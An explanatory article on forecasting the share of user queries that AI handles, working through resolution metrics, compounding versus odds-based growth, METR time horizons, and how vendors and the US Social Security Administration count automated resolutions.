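# How fast AI could take over a growing share of user queries

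## The question and the terms it needs

The share of user queries that artificial intelligence (AI) handles is the proportion of questions and requests that an AI system resolves without help from a person or a stronger system. These queries may be customer-service chats, workplace questions, web searches or chatbot prompts. Companies publish this figure for their own services, and forecasters project it forward.

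Suppose AI closes two of every three customer-service chats at a company today, about the share that OpenAI's *Klarna* gives for the payments firm's AI assistant in its first month. A typical practical question is when it will close 98 of every 100. A common way to answer is to extrapolate a rate of improvement, such as "10% a month", which puts the date only months away. Whether that answer is sound depends on what the two-thirds counts and what the 10% multiplies, both of which are less obvious than they look.

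### How an AI support system works

A modern support system is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the training as a cycle of guessing, checking and updating. The program guesses the next word of a passage from a huge collection of text, the guess is compared with the actual word, and a mathematical procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program to make the right word more likely. A question is also text that the program can continue, and the most likely continuation is often the answer. Further training then teaches the program to follow instructions.

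A language model's choice of words is partly random. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives this as the reason the same question can get different answers on different occasions. So a model may answer a given question well nine times in ten, and "can it answer this?" has no simple yes-or-no answer.

A model alone cannot look up an order or send a refund. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the European Union's AI Act, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

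Suppose a bank uses Fin, the support agent sold by the software company Intercom, and a customer writes that a new card has not arrived. The message would go through roughly the stages described in Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine*. Software screens the message for things the agent should not answer, such as requests for confidential information, and rewords it if the meaning is unclear. It checks whether the bank has set up a fixed reply or an automatic procedure for this kind of message. Then it searches the material the bank has approved (help articles, past conversations, customer data) and passes the relevant parts to the language model with the question. The model drafts a reply, asks the customer to clarify, or triggers an action in another system. A last check compares the draft with the question and the bank's documents. If the message fails a safety test at any stage, the customer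 gets a notice that Fin cannot answer, and the chat goes to a person.

Much of what such a system can do depends on the company that installs it. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes the agents at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. Nubank's engineers converted the written procedures that human staff follow into ordered steps for the model. For a missing card, the agent opens the case, fetches the delivery records, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a new card if the problem remains. The agent also needs tools, which are software it can call on to fetch those records or order that card. No model, however good, can finish this case without a tool for reissuing cards. A support agent often has between 5 and 15 tools.

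The company also decides when Fin hands a chat to staff. By default, this happens when the customer clearly asks for a person, shows strong frustration, or gets stuck in a loop. Companies can add rules that depend on data (orders above a certain value go to staff) and instructions in ordinary language (anyone who asks for advice on medical doses goes to staff). They also choose who sees Fin, and its introductory course gives the example of showing it only to logged-in users.

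These settings affect the numbers. Intercom warns users of Fin that most customers accept an offer to talk to a human even when the AI could have solved their problem. Companies may want some of these handoffs. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support team can usually raise customers' satisfaction with its AI by sending hard cases and frustrated people straight to staff, though the AI then closes a smaller share of cases.

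### Three kinds of takeover

So far, "taking over" has meant that AI replaces human staff, and the remaining queries are the chats that still reach an employee. People also use the phrase in two other settings, where AI replaces something else.

In web search, AI takes over work from the user rather than from an employee. Traditional search returns a ranked list of links for the user to read, while Google's AI Mode writes an answer. According to PPC Land's *AI Mode*, it breaks a request into many related searches and composes one response with supporting links. Google says AI Mode will sometimes show a set of web links instead when confidence in the AI response is too low. The leftover queries in web search are those where the user still has to open the links and work out the answer.

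One AI model can also take over queries from another. Large models cost more per query than small ones, so an operator can save money by sending each query to the cheapest model likely to answer it acceptably. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) announced a feature that picks a model for its coding assistant according to the complexity of the request and the models available at the time. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) works through a case in which one model costs 25 times as much per query as another. If the operator sends 5% of queries to the expensive model and the rest to the cheap one, the bill falls to about one-eleventh of what it would be with the expensive model alone. This assumes that hard queries are no longer than easy ones. If they are much longer, most of the saving disappears.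 The unresolved share here is the 5% of queries that still need the expensive model, and the process need not involve a person.

The replacements can proceed at very different speeds within one service. Intercom's Fin first used versions of GPT as its main answering model, and later Anthropic's Sonnet. Intercom then trained its own model, Apex, which costs roughly one-fifth as much to run as using the leading laboratories' models directly, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*, which announced the change, reports that Apex was already running nearly all English-language chat and email conversations. The switch took a single product launch because one company controlled it. The replacement of human agents advanced much less. At one large gaming customer, the resolution rate rose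 from 68% to 75%.

### One stream of 1,000 queries

Even if we consider only the queries AI takes over from staff, "AI's share" could mean several different percentages. For example, a support department might receive 1,000 queries in a month, of which its AI system could answer 900 acceptably (90%). The company sends 700 to the system (70%), which closes 600 (60%), and people handle the other 400.

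| Term | What it measures | In this stream |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Queries in a fixed set that the system answers acceptably in a test, whether or not anyone uses it for them | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |
| Adoption | Queries that users or organisations actually route to the AI | 700 of 1,000, or 70% |
| Share handled | Queries the AI handles, divided by all queries in a stated stream over a stated period | 600 of 1,000, or 60% |
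| Unresolved share | One minus the share handled | 400 of 1,000, or 40% |

People use "the share AI handles" to mean any of the first three. A developer who has tested the system on these queries will say it handles 90%. A manager who counts the chats in which it took part will say 70%. The Klarna figure appears to be this kind of number, since it counts conversations the assistant had. Someone planning next year's staffing will count only the chats that employees never have to deal with, and say 60%.

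Usage differs even within one company. Intercom's *Fin AI Agent Automation Rate* uses the kind of rate that gives 60% to measure how much of the support volume AI is handling. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate*, a marketing guide, counts every conversation the agent took on as "handled", whether or not it solved the problem, and divides the number solved by that total. That gives yet another figure for the same month, 86% (600 of 700).

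Intercom's automation rate is the involvement rate multiplied by the resolution rate, here 70% times 86%, or 60%. Both factors depend on what counts as involvement, and Intercom changed that definition in mid-2026. Its notice to users of Fin gives the example of a business with 1,000 conversations, of which the AI resolved 250. The AI was active in 750, but in 250 of those it had no chance to answer because the business had told it to pass such cases on. Excluding those cases raises the resolution rate from 33% (250 out of 750) to 50% (250 out of 500). The automation rate stays at 25%, because only the definition changed. Someone tracking the resolution rate across that summer could mistake the new definition for progress, which is a good reason to project the share of all queries instead.

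A company with 90% coverage might still hold back 300 queries out of 1,000 from its AI. Fin's *Involvement Rate* lists the usual causes: routing rules that send conversations straight to staff, an AI that works on chat but not on email, and gaps in the company's written material.

A deeper difficulty is that the company has no list of the 900. Elbakoury and colleagues construct an extreme case with two models, though the same logic would apply to a model and a member of staff. A cheap model is right on 90% of queries and an expensive one on 99%, and nothing about a query shows in advance whether the cheap model will get it wrong. To get 98% correct overall, the operator has to send about 89% of queries to the expensive model. That leaves 11% for the cheap model, even though its coverage is 90%. Real queries carry some clues to their difficulty, so real operators can do better than this, but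 they can't tell from a high test score how much better.

The stream of 1,000 also shows that a system's ability and the share of queries it handles can grow by different amounts. Suppose the 100 queries beyond the system's ability are spread evenly across the stream, and that it closes only queries it can answer. The 700 it receives then include 630 it could answer, of which it closes 600. If the model improves until it can answer everything, but the routing and the success rate stay the same, it closes about 667 queries, and the share handled rises from 60% to 67%. If instead the model stays the same but receives the whole stream, it closes about 857, and the share rises to 86%. In this example, the change in routing has the larger effect, and a forecaster who tracked only the model would miss it.

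### Percentage points and relative percentages

A rise from 60% to 66% is a rise of 6 percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. The same change is also a relative rise of 10%, because 6 is a tenth of 60, and a relative fall of 15% in the unresolved share, which drops from 40% to 34%.

Writers can describe the same improvement with whichever figure suits them. The gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68% to 75%, a gain of 7 percentage points, or about 10% in relative terms. Fin's announcement described it as a 22% reduction in unresolved conversations, which is equally correct and the largest of the three figures.

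The descriptions differ more as accuracy approaches 100%. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a 99% accurate model that keeps "95% of its quality". Its accuracy drops only to 94.05%, but its errors rise nearly sixfold, from 1% to 5.95% of queries. They recommend stating such losses in percentage points.

For the AI to resolve 98% of chats instead of two-thirds, the unresolved share has to fall from 33% to 2%. About 16 of every 17 chats that now reach a person would no longer do so. Measured by the share the AI resolves, the same change is a gain of 31 percentage points, or a relative rise of 47%, which can make it sound smaller.

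### What a projection needs

To put a date on that, a forecaster first needs to define which queries belong in the stream and what counts as handling one. The starting share has to be measured using the same definitions. It is 60% in the stream of 1,000, so a projection that starts from the 90% in the test report leaves out most of the growth it should predict.

The forecaster also needs a rough idea of what the queries are. If the 400 that people still handle are much like the 600 the AI closes, and people handle them only because the AI hasn't been switched on for email, the AI could take them over quickly. If they are disputed charges, furious customers and requests for which no tool exists, the next hundred may take longer than the last hundred did.

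The last thing needed is a growth rule, a statement of what changes each month and by how much. "10% a month" is incomplete because it leaves out what the 10% is a percentage of.

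## Compounding growth and what the percentage applies to

Jason Calacanis gave a clear example of the "10% a month" argument in the 1 March 2024 episode of *All-In*, a podcast in which he and three other technology investors discuss the news. He said that AI customer support would reach "98% of queries done this year" if it got 10% better each month, and 98% or 99% in four years if it got 10% better each year. *E168* (2025), part of All-In Predictions, a website that grades the hosts' forecasts, quotes both statements.

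Neither statement includes a starting share, but the hosts were discussing one at the time. Klarna had announced that week that its chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats (Fortune, 2024), and the show notes for All-In Podcast's *E168* (2024) link to the press release. An automated summary by TubeGraph places the two-thirds figure less than a minute into the Klarna segment, while another, Summify's *E168*, gives the figure as 70%.

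The arithmetic suggests that Calacanis used two-thirds. Multiplying that share by 1.1 each period gives:

66.7% → 73.3% → 80.7% → 88.7% → 97.6%

Four rises of 10% lead almost exactly to 98%, which matches the "four years". To end at 98% or 99% after four such rises, a share must start between 66.9% and 67.6%. A start of 70% would pass 100% in the fourth year. The "this year" half of the claim allows a wider range of starting shares, because at 10% a month any share above 38% would reach 98% by the end of December.

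The next number in the series is 107.4%. An AI system can't handle 1,074 queries out of every 1,000, so the method must go wrong before the total passes 100%.

Out of every 1,000 queries, people handle 333 at the start. The AI takes over 67 of these in the first period, or a fifth of them. In the fourth period it takes over 89 of the 113 that remain, or nearly four-fifths. So when the AI's share of all queries grows at a constant rate, it takes over a larger fraction of the remaining queries each period.

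### Four ways to apply 10%

"Improving 10%" could mean several calculations. Let *s* be the share of queries handled, *u* the share unresolved and *t* the number of periods. At the start, s0 is two-thirds and u0 is one-third.

Calacanis apparently multiplied the share by 1.1. Someone else might, each period, add 10 percentage points or cut the unresolved share by a tenth, so that 333 unresolved queries become 300 and then 270.

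A forecaster could also raise the odds by a tenth. The odds are the number of queries the AI handles for each one it doesn't, so they are 2 when it handles two-thirds of queries and 49 when it handles 98%.

| What changes each period | Formula | Share after 1 period | Share after 10 periods | Periods to reach 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share handled grows 10% | s(t) = s0 × 1.1^t | 73.3% | Impossible (173%) | About 4 |
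| The share handled gains 10 points | s(t) = s0 + 0.10 × t | 76.7% | Impossible (167%) | 4 |
| The unresolved share shrinks 10% | u(t) = u0 × 0.9^t | 70.0% | 88.4% | 27 |
| The odds grow 10% | o(t) = o0 × 1.1^t, where o = s/u | 68.8% | 83.8% | 34 |

The last column comes from solving each formula for *t*. Compounding the share at 10% takes ln(0.98 ÷ 0.667) ÷ ln(1.1), or 4.04 periods, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 10 points per period takes 3.1 periods, so the service reaches 98% during the fourth. Shrinking the unresolved share by 10% per period takes ln(0.02 ÷ 0.333) ÷ ln(0.9), or 26.7 periods, and raising the odds by 10% per period takes ln(49 ÷ 2) ÷ ln(1.1), or 33.6.

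With monthly periods counted from March 2024, a service reaches 98% in July 2024 if its share compounds, in June 2026 if its unresolved share shrinks, and in January 2027 if its odds grow. With yearly periods, the dates are 2028, 2051 and 2058. Calacanis's two scenarios were at most four years apart, but the choice of formula moves the slower, yearly scenario by up to 30 years.

The starting share matters much less. Starting from 70%, it takes 26 periods instead of 27 if the percentage applies to the unresolved share, and 32 instead of 34 if it applies to the odds.

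Some of these formulas describe real kinds of work. A company that writes procedures for its AI one at a time, as Nubank's engineers do, might gain the same number of percentage points each month if every procedure covered the same number of queries. The gains would end when it ran out of procedures to write. A team that fixes a tenth of the AI's failures every month would shrink the unresolved share by 10% a month. Growth in the odds is a standard model of one technology replacing another.

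It is hard to think of a process that would make a share compound from two-thirds to 98%. Even one 10% rise at that level is a large step by the other measures. When Intercom's Fin went from resolving 68% of the gaming company's conversations to 75%, the share rose by 10%, but the odds of resolution rose by 41%, from about 2.1 to 3.

To go from two-thirds to 98% in the ten months between the episode and the end of 2024, a service had to cut its unresolved share by about 25% a month. That is equivalent to raising the odds of resolution by about 38% a month, or the resolved share by only 3.9% a month.

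### Log-odds

A share can't grow at a constant positive rate forever, because it can't exceed 100%. A share that starts at s0 and grows at a constant rate *r* reaches 100% after ln(1 ÷ s0) ÷ ln(1 + r) periods. From two-thirds, that takes 4.3 periods at 10% and 41 periods at 1%, so a lower rate only delays the impossible result. A share above 90.9% would exceed 100% after one period of 10% growth.

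The odds have no such limit. They are 99 when the AI handles 99% of queries and 999 when it handles 99.9%. The corresponding share, o ÷ (1 + o), stays below 100% however large the odds get, so the odds can grow by 10% a month indefinitely.

Forecasters often work with the natural logarithm of the odds, which they call the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(s ÷ u)

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so when the odds grow by 10%, the log-odds rise by ln(1.1), or about 0.095, whatever the starting point. The log-odds are 0 at a share of 50%, 0.69 at two-thirds, 2.20 at 90%, 3.89 at 98% and 4.60 at 99%.

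On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as big a step as going from 50% to two-thirds, because each roughly doubles the odds. If the odds grow by 10% per period, each step takes about seven periods, even though the first covers 10 in every 1,000 queries and the second covers 167.

The formula allows the odds to grow forever but doesn't guarantee that they will. If some queries will always need a person, AI's share will level off below 100%, and the odds will stop growing too.

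### Early growth on an S-shaped curve

When the odds grow at a constant rate, the share follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. It rises slowly at first, speeds up until it reaches 50%, and then slows down. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, traces the curve to Pierre-François Verhulst, who used it in 1838 to describe populations with limited resources. In the version for new technologies, adopters influence people who haven't yet adopted the product. Growth is slow at the start because there are few adopters to persuade others, and slow at the end because there are few people left to persuade.

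Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, applied this idea to one technology replacing another and found that it fit data on a wide variety of substitutions. Other researchers have used their model for synthetic and natural rubber, and for plastic and natural leather. *Killer Technologies* (2019) describes checking the fit by dividing the new product's market share by the rest of the market and plotting this ratio, the odds, over time on a logarithmic scale. If the points form a straight line, the odds are growing at a constant rate.

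*On the changeover timescales of technology transitions and induced efficiency changes* (2012) gives the equation behind the curve. Over a short time Δt, the share S changes by

ΔS = S × (1 − S) × Δt ÷ T

where T is a constant that sets the speed. Dividing both sides by S gives the relative growth of the share, which is proportional to 1 − S, the part of the market still to win. So the relative growth rate falls as the share rises. If the odds grow by 10% a month, T is about 10.5 months. The share then grows by 9.9% a month when it is at 1%, by 3.1% when it is at two-thirds, and by 0.9% when it is at 90%.

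The best argument for compounding is that while the share is small, 1 − S is close to 1, so the S-shaped curve is nearly the same as exponential growth. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) notes that Fisher and Pry's model predicts exponential growth in the early stage for this reason. The next table starts both calculations from a share of 1%.

| Months | Share grows 10% a month | Odds grow 10% a month |
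|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 24 | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| 36 | 30.9% | 23.8% |
| 48 | 97.0% | 49.5% |

A forecaster who compounds the share is off by less than one percentage point for the first two years. After four years, the same forecaster expects AI to handle nearly all queries when it actually handles half. The error is easy to miss because two years of accurate forecasts seem like good evidence for the method.

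Two-thirds is already past the midpoint of the curve, so the defence doesn't cover Calacanis's calculation. If Klarna was unusual, and AI's share across all companies in early 2024 was still small enough for compounding to work, then that share was too small to reach 98% in 2024 at 10% a month. A service that starts at 10% and compounds at that rate needs 24 months to reach 98%, even if we ignore the slowdown. To get there in 2024, it had to start above 38%, where growth on the S-shaped curve has already slowed to 6% a month.

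### Ability can compound, but needs converting

People who say that AI is improving by 10% a month often mean that it is getting more capable, and some measures of capability have no upper limit. The best-known is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, usually by paying people to do them. It then tests an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human working time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

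A test score, like a share, can't exceed 100%. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) explains that accuracy therefore can't show whether growth is exponential. A time horizon doesn't have this limit, so it can go from minutes to hours to weeks.

METR (2026) estimates that the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 196 days, which is growth of about 11% a month. So "10% a month" was a reasonable rate for Calacanis to suppose, at least for ability on software tasks.

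It still needs converting into a share of queries. The formula that METR uses, as Ge and colleagues write it, gives the probability *p* that a model with time horizon *h* succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*. Rearranged in terms of odds, it is

p ÷ (1 − p) = (h ÷ t)^β

where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that all the queries in a stream are equally hard and that the time horizon grows by 10% a month. The odds of success are then multiplied by 1.1^β each month. If β is 1, they also grow by 10%, and the system goes from two-thirds to 98% in 34 months. If β is 0.5, it takes 67 months, and if β is 2, it takes 17.

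To get there in ten months, β would have to be about 3.4, which means that doubling the length of a task would cut the model's odds of success about tenfold. Even in this simple case, 10% more ability doesn't add a fixed amount to the share handled. Real streams mix easy and hard queries, which complicates the conversion further.

Ability might not keep growing at a constant rate either. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data on 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their curve is steepest at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth was already slowing. They suggest that progress came from two technologies, first the basic language model and later training models to reason step by step. Each follows its own S-shaped curve, and the second took off as the first levelled out, so the two curves multiplied together can look exponential for a while. On this view, growth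 continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

Ge and colleagues' curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. They don't consider this a fair comparison, because the two methods minimise different kinds of error, and they think continued exponential growth is plausible too. METR argues that S-shaped curves are unreliable here because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

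Later models contradicted the predicted early plateau. An S-shaped curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after that point, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted curve should level off below roughly five hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it was running short of hard enough tasks and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current ones.

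The growth rate may not stay constant. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers what happens if effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, keeps growing exponentially. Capabilities might also grow exponentially, or only by equal steps, or anything in between. If AI systems increasingly improve their own successors, growth could become faster than exponential. A forecast that assumes 10% every month could therefore be too high or too low.

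### The argument as a set of premises

Calacanis's faster scenario depends on four premises:

1. AI handles about two-thirds of queries now.
2. It improves by 10% every month.
3. The 10% applies to the share handled.
4. The queries that remain are no harder than the ones AI already handles.

The starting share is roughly right for Klarna in one month. But Klarna's figure may include chats that its assistant didn't resolve, and its chats are a small part of all customer queries. Still, a somewhat lower starting share wouldn't change much.

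The second was a supposition, and Calacanis treated it as one by offering both a monthly and a yearly rate. METR's results make it plausible for AI ability, though they come from software tasks, not customer support.

The third is false for any forecast that continues long enough, and it is already a bad approximation at two-thirds. The two rates should also be kept apart for an economic reason. Fisher and Pry, in a passage quoted in *Killer Technologies*, warn that the speed of a substitution is "not a simple measure of the pace of technical advance". The speed depends on the size of the new product's advantage over the old one. A small technical improvement could move many queries at once if it made AI clearly cheaper than staff, while a large improvement might move few if customers still preferred people.

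The fourth was doubtful even in the episode. According to Shortform's summary (2024), David Sacks, another of the hosts, said that AI was good at the first level of support, meaning common questions, and was starting on the second, but that the most complex cases would still need people. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot*, a hands-on review, describes a bot that seemed to discuss only approved subjects. When the reviewer asked for customers' most common questions, it listed ones such as how to make a payment and what to do about missing goods. If the AI took over questions like these first, the remaining third was probably harder.

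But suppose the fourth premise is true, and the next improvement is equally likely to resolve any of the remaining queries. If each month's work resolves a tenth of them, the unresolved share shrinks by 10% a month, and the AI reaches 98% after 27 months. Reaching 98% in four months requires the stronger assumption that the remaining queries get easier to resolve as their number falls, so that the AI takes over a fifth of them in the first month and four-fifths in the fourth.

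### What the missed date refutes

AI did not handle 98% of customer queries by the end of 2024, and All-In Predictions grades the forecast as wrong. The main evidence for that grade is a benchmark from the chat software company Comm100, in which chatbots fully resolved about 45% to 46% of chats in both 2023 and 2024.

That is a fair judgment of the date, but Calacanis claimed that the result would follow if the rate held, so the missed date shows only that the rate was wrong or that the result doesn't follow from it.

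Which of these failed depends on what the 10% meant. If it meant growth in the share, the 98% follows by arithmetic, so the rate must have been too high. Comm100's figures suggest that the share barely grew among its customers. If the 10% meant growth in ability, the rate may have been about right, and the mistake was to treat ability and share as the same thing. METR's doubling time makes the second explanation more plausible, but its software tasks are too different from Comm100's support chats to settle the question. In either case, the missed date doesn't show that AI was improving slowly.

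The slower scenario, 10% a year, isn't due until 2028. Even if it comes true, that won't confirm a 10% rate of improvement in the ordinary sense. To go from resolving two-thirds of queries to 98% in four years, a service must every year halve its unresolved share and more than double the odds that it resolves a query, which few people would describe as getting 10% better a year.

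## What counts as a handled query

The two figures at either end of Calacanis's forecast count different things. Klarna's two-thirds appears to include every chat its assistant took part in, while Comm100's 45% to 46% covers only chats that bots closed by themselves. Comparing them directly would make it look as if AI got worse at customer support in 2024.

The table shows how much the definition can change the share. It uses the earlier support department, scaled up from 1,000 queries to 10,000 chats in a month. The first two rows multiply the earlier figures by ten, and all the numbers are invented. Each row adds a condition to the rows above it.

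| What "handled" means | Chats that qualify | Share of all chats |
|---|---|---|
| The AI replied first | 7,000 | 70% |
| No person joined the chat | 6,000 | 60% |
| The customer did not come back about the problem within a week | 5,400 | 54% |
| The customer confirmed that the answer helped | 1,500 | 15% |
| An independent reviewer found the answer right | 1,400 | 14% |
| The customer's problem went away | 1,300 | 13% |

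The last two rows differ because a right answer doesn't always solve the problem. For example, the AI can correctly explain how to track a parcel that the courier has lost.

The biggest drop, from 54% to 15%, comes mostly from customers who leave without confirming that their problem was solved, as people who get what they need often do. Suppose reviewers check all 5,400 chats, including the 3,900 that ended this way, and find that the AI gave the right answer in 4,500 and solved the problem in 4,100. The AI's real share is then about 41%. Requiring a confirmation therefore undercounts the queries the AI handled, while the looser rules overcount them.

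That leaves 1,900 chats that ended without a person and without a solution. These are false closures, and they make up 32% of the 6,000 chats the AI closed.

### How Fin counts a resolution

Intercom, which renamed itself Fin in 2026, publishes detailed rules for what counts as a resolution because it bills by them. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) describes two kinds. A resolution is confirmed when the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed when the customer leaves without asking for more help. For companies that use Fin with another firm's support software, Fin assumes a resolution after 24 hours without a reply from the customer.

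A customer's silence doesn't always count as a resolution. Fin must have answered a question, so a reply to a greeting isn't enough. If Fin's last message is a question and the customer never responds, the chat counts as abandoned. Intercom also deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period.

A chat still counts as resolved if an employee takes it over or closes it by hand after Fin has answered, as long as the customer hasn't asked for more help. On Intercom's own software, a chat can count as resolved even if the customer asks for a person. This happens when a company has set Fin to collect details before the handoff and the customer stops replying at that point. The rules for other firms' software count a chat as unresolved if the customer asked for a person, and they mention no such exception.

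Other descriptions of Fin make the rule sound stricter. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* says that companies pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Fin's marketing guide says that Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions". The guide also advises buyers to ask whether a vendor counts inactivity timeouts as resolutions, which Fin does under its own rules.

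The support software company Zendesk has a stricter standard. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a chat counts only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI check has found the agent's response relevant. The longer wait gives unhappy customers more time to return. The check is weaker than an independent review, because a relevant answer can still be wrong.

### Five hard cases

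Suppose a customer asks Fin, Intercom's AI agent, why a payment failed, gets three useless answers and gives up. Under the rules on Intercom's help page, the business using Fin pays for an assumed resolution because the customer left after an answer without asking for more help. If Fin detects the frustration first and passes the chat to staff, the business pays nothing.

Customers who give up on a bot are unlikely to return to it and report that their issue wasn't resolved. Gartner (2026), a research firm, found that only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience. Fin's guide cites other Gartner surveys in which just 14% of customers felt self-service had fully resolved their issue, while vendors reported 65%. Vendors and customers may not have been describing the same interactions, so the gap is only a rough sign of how common false closures are.

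A confident wrong answer is harder to detect, because the customer may confirm it. A customer told that the return period is 60 days, when it is 30, will say thanks and discover the mistake a month later. Of the rules in the table, only an independent check would catch this in time.

It makes sense to count some correct refusals as handled queries. If a customer demands a refund that the company's policy rules out, and the AI explains why, the query is handled even if the customer rates the chat badly, because an employee could have done no more. But if the AI rightly refuses to advise on a medical dose and sends the customer to staff, the query belongs in the unresolved share, because a person still has to do the work.

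Intercom deducts a resolution when a customer returns to the same conversation, but its rule doesn't mention phone calls. If a customer calls the next day, the chat apparently still counts as resolved, and the company pays for both the AI and the employee. In the example month, 600 customers came back. If 200 of them returned to the same chat and 400 phoned, and Fin had given an answer in every chat, Intercom's rule would give 5,800 resolutions, or 58%.

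In the last case, the AI writes a full reply and an employee reads it and clicks "send". The query still needed a person, so it counts as unresolved, though the AI may save the employee a lot of time. If writing a reply takes ten minutes and checking a draft takes one, one employee can do the work of ten on these queries without changing the share handled. Forecasting staffing therefore requires measuring employees' time as well.

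### Paying for each resolution

Intercom charges $0.99 per resolution by its AI agent, Fin, and at most once per conversation. Intercom argues in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that this ties its revenue to Fin's performance. A vendor that charges for every chat earns the same amount whether or not the reply is useful.

The weakness is that Intercom defines the resolutions it bills for. In the example month, 5,800 resolutions would cost $5,742, or $1.40 for each of the 4,100 solved problems. About $1,700 of that would be for chats that solved nothing. Intercom earns more whenever customers leave without asking for a person, whether because the answer was better or because the button for reaching a person was harder to find.

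Buyers have a reason to object to false closures because they pay for them, and Intercom lets them look up every conversation it billed. Fin's default settings are also some evidence of Intercom's good faith. Fin hands frustrated customers to staff, so Intercom forgoes the 99 cents it might have earned from each one who left instead.

In March 2026 Intercom widened what it charges for, from resolutions to "outcomes". An outcome occurs when Fin completes the action a company set it up to perform, which may end with a planned handoff to a person. In a billing dispute, for example, Fin might gather the facts, make changes in other systems, and then pass the case to an employee for the confirmation that company policy requires. Intercom earned nothing for that work under the old pricing.

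Charging for planned handoffs is reasonable, but it means the bill no longer shows how many chats the AI resolved. If, for example, 400 of the 1,000 chats the AI passes to staff are planned handoffs, billable outcomes rise from 5,800 to 6,200, even though staff still handle the same chats. Intercom calculates Fin's resolution rate separately and says the new pricing doesn't affect it, so a forecaster should use that rate rather than the number of outcomes.

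### Replying and closing at Comm100's customers

Chatbots reply to many more chats than they resolve. Comm100's *Live Chat Benchmark Report 2025* (2025) draws on more than 220 million live chat interactions. Among companies that use Comm100's chatbot, bots "handled" 73.8% of chats in 2024, which means only that the bot took the chat. They resolved 45.8% without a person.

The report describes the 45.8% resolution rate as a share of all incoming chats, but its industry table contradicts this. Manufacturers' bots handled 53.3% of chats and had a resolution rate of 79.0%. If that rate were a share of all chats, the bots would have resolved more chats than they handled, so it must be a share of the chats they handled. A later Comm100 article, *What Percentage of Customer Service Chats Can AI Chatbots Resolve?*, calculates the rate that way. At online gambling companies, bots take about 76 of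 every 100 chats and resolve 29, which the article gives as a rate of 38.1%.

Multiplying the two published rates gives the approximate share of all chats that bots closed:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot took the chat | 62.7% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Bot resolved it, as a share of chats it took | 46.0% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| Bot resolved it, as a share of all chats | 29% | 34% | 34% |

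The share of all chats that AI resolved at these companies rose by about 5 percentage points in 2024, even though the published resolution rate barely moved. Bots took many more chats and closed them at about the same rate. The share then stopped growing in 2025. Calacanis's forecast of 98% is comparable to the 34% share of all chats, not the 46% resolution rate, so it missed by more than it seemed to.

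Even the 34% may include many chats that ended without solving the customer's problem. Non-profit organisations had the highest resolution rate in 2025, at 97.7%, which Comm100 suggests could be partly because no employee was available. Under this rule, a bot that can't pass chats to an employee is counted as resolving all of them. Customer satisfaction with the chatbots was 49.3%, compared with 92.6% for chats that a bot passed to an employee. Comm100 warns that the resolution rate doesn't measure the quality of answers.

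The gap can be wider still. Chatarmin's *Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.9 million resolved support requests from 131 shops that use its platform. AI or a fixed workflow automated 32.9% of them in some way, but AI resolved only 4.9% with no human involvement.

### The dispute over Social Security's phone line

In July 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, announced that it now served 90% of the calls it handled through "automated self-service options or convenient callbacks". *FACT CHECK* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, rejected the claim and reported that automation handled only 40.7% of calls.

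Both figures could be correct, because a callback comes from an employee. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit that Warren requested, reports that in the year to September 2025, automation served 34.7 million callers, employees called back 23.8 million, and another 9.3 million waited on hold until an employee answered. Automation and callbacks together made up 86% of the calls served, close to the agency's 90%. Automation alone made up 51%, or 37% if the total also includes people who gave up or got a busy signal.

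All of these figures are less precise than they appear. For part of the year, the phone system counted automated responses instead of calls, so a caller who asked about a replacement card and then about an office's location counted twice. The agency fixed this in April 2025, and the auditors describe the count as accurate from May onwards, but the total for the year may still be too high.

The agency also doesn't know how many automated calls solved the caller's problem. It offers a post-call survey to people who speak with an employee, and 87% of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who deal only with the automated system don't get this survey.

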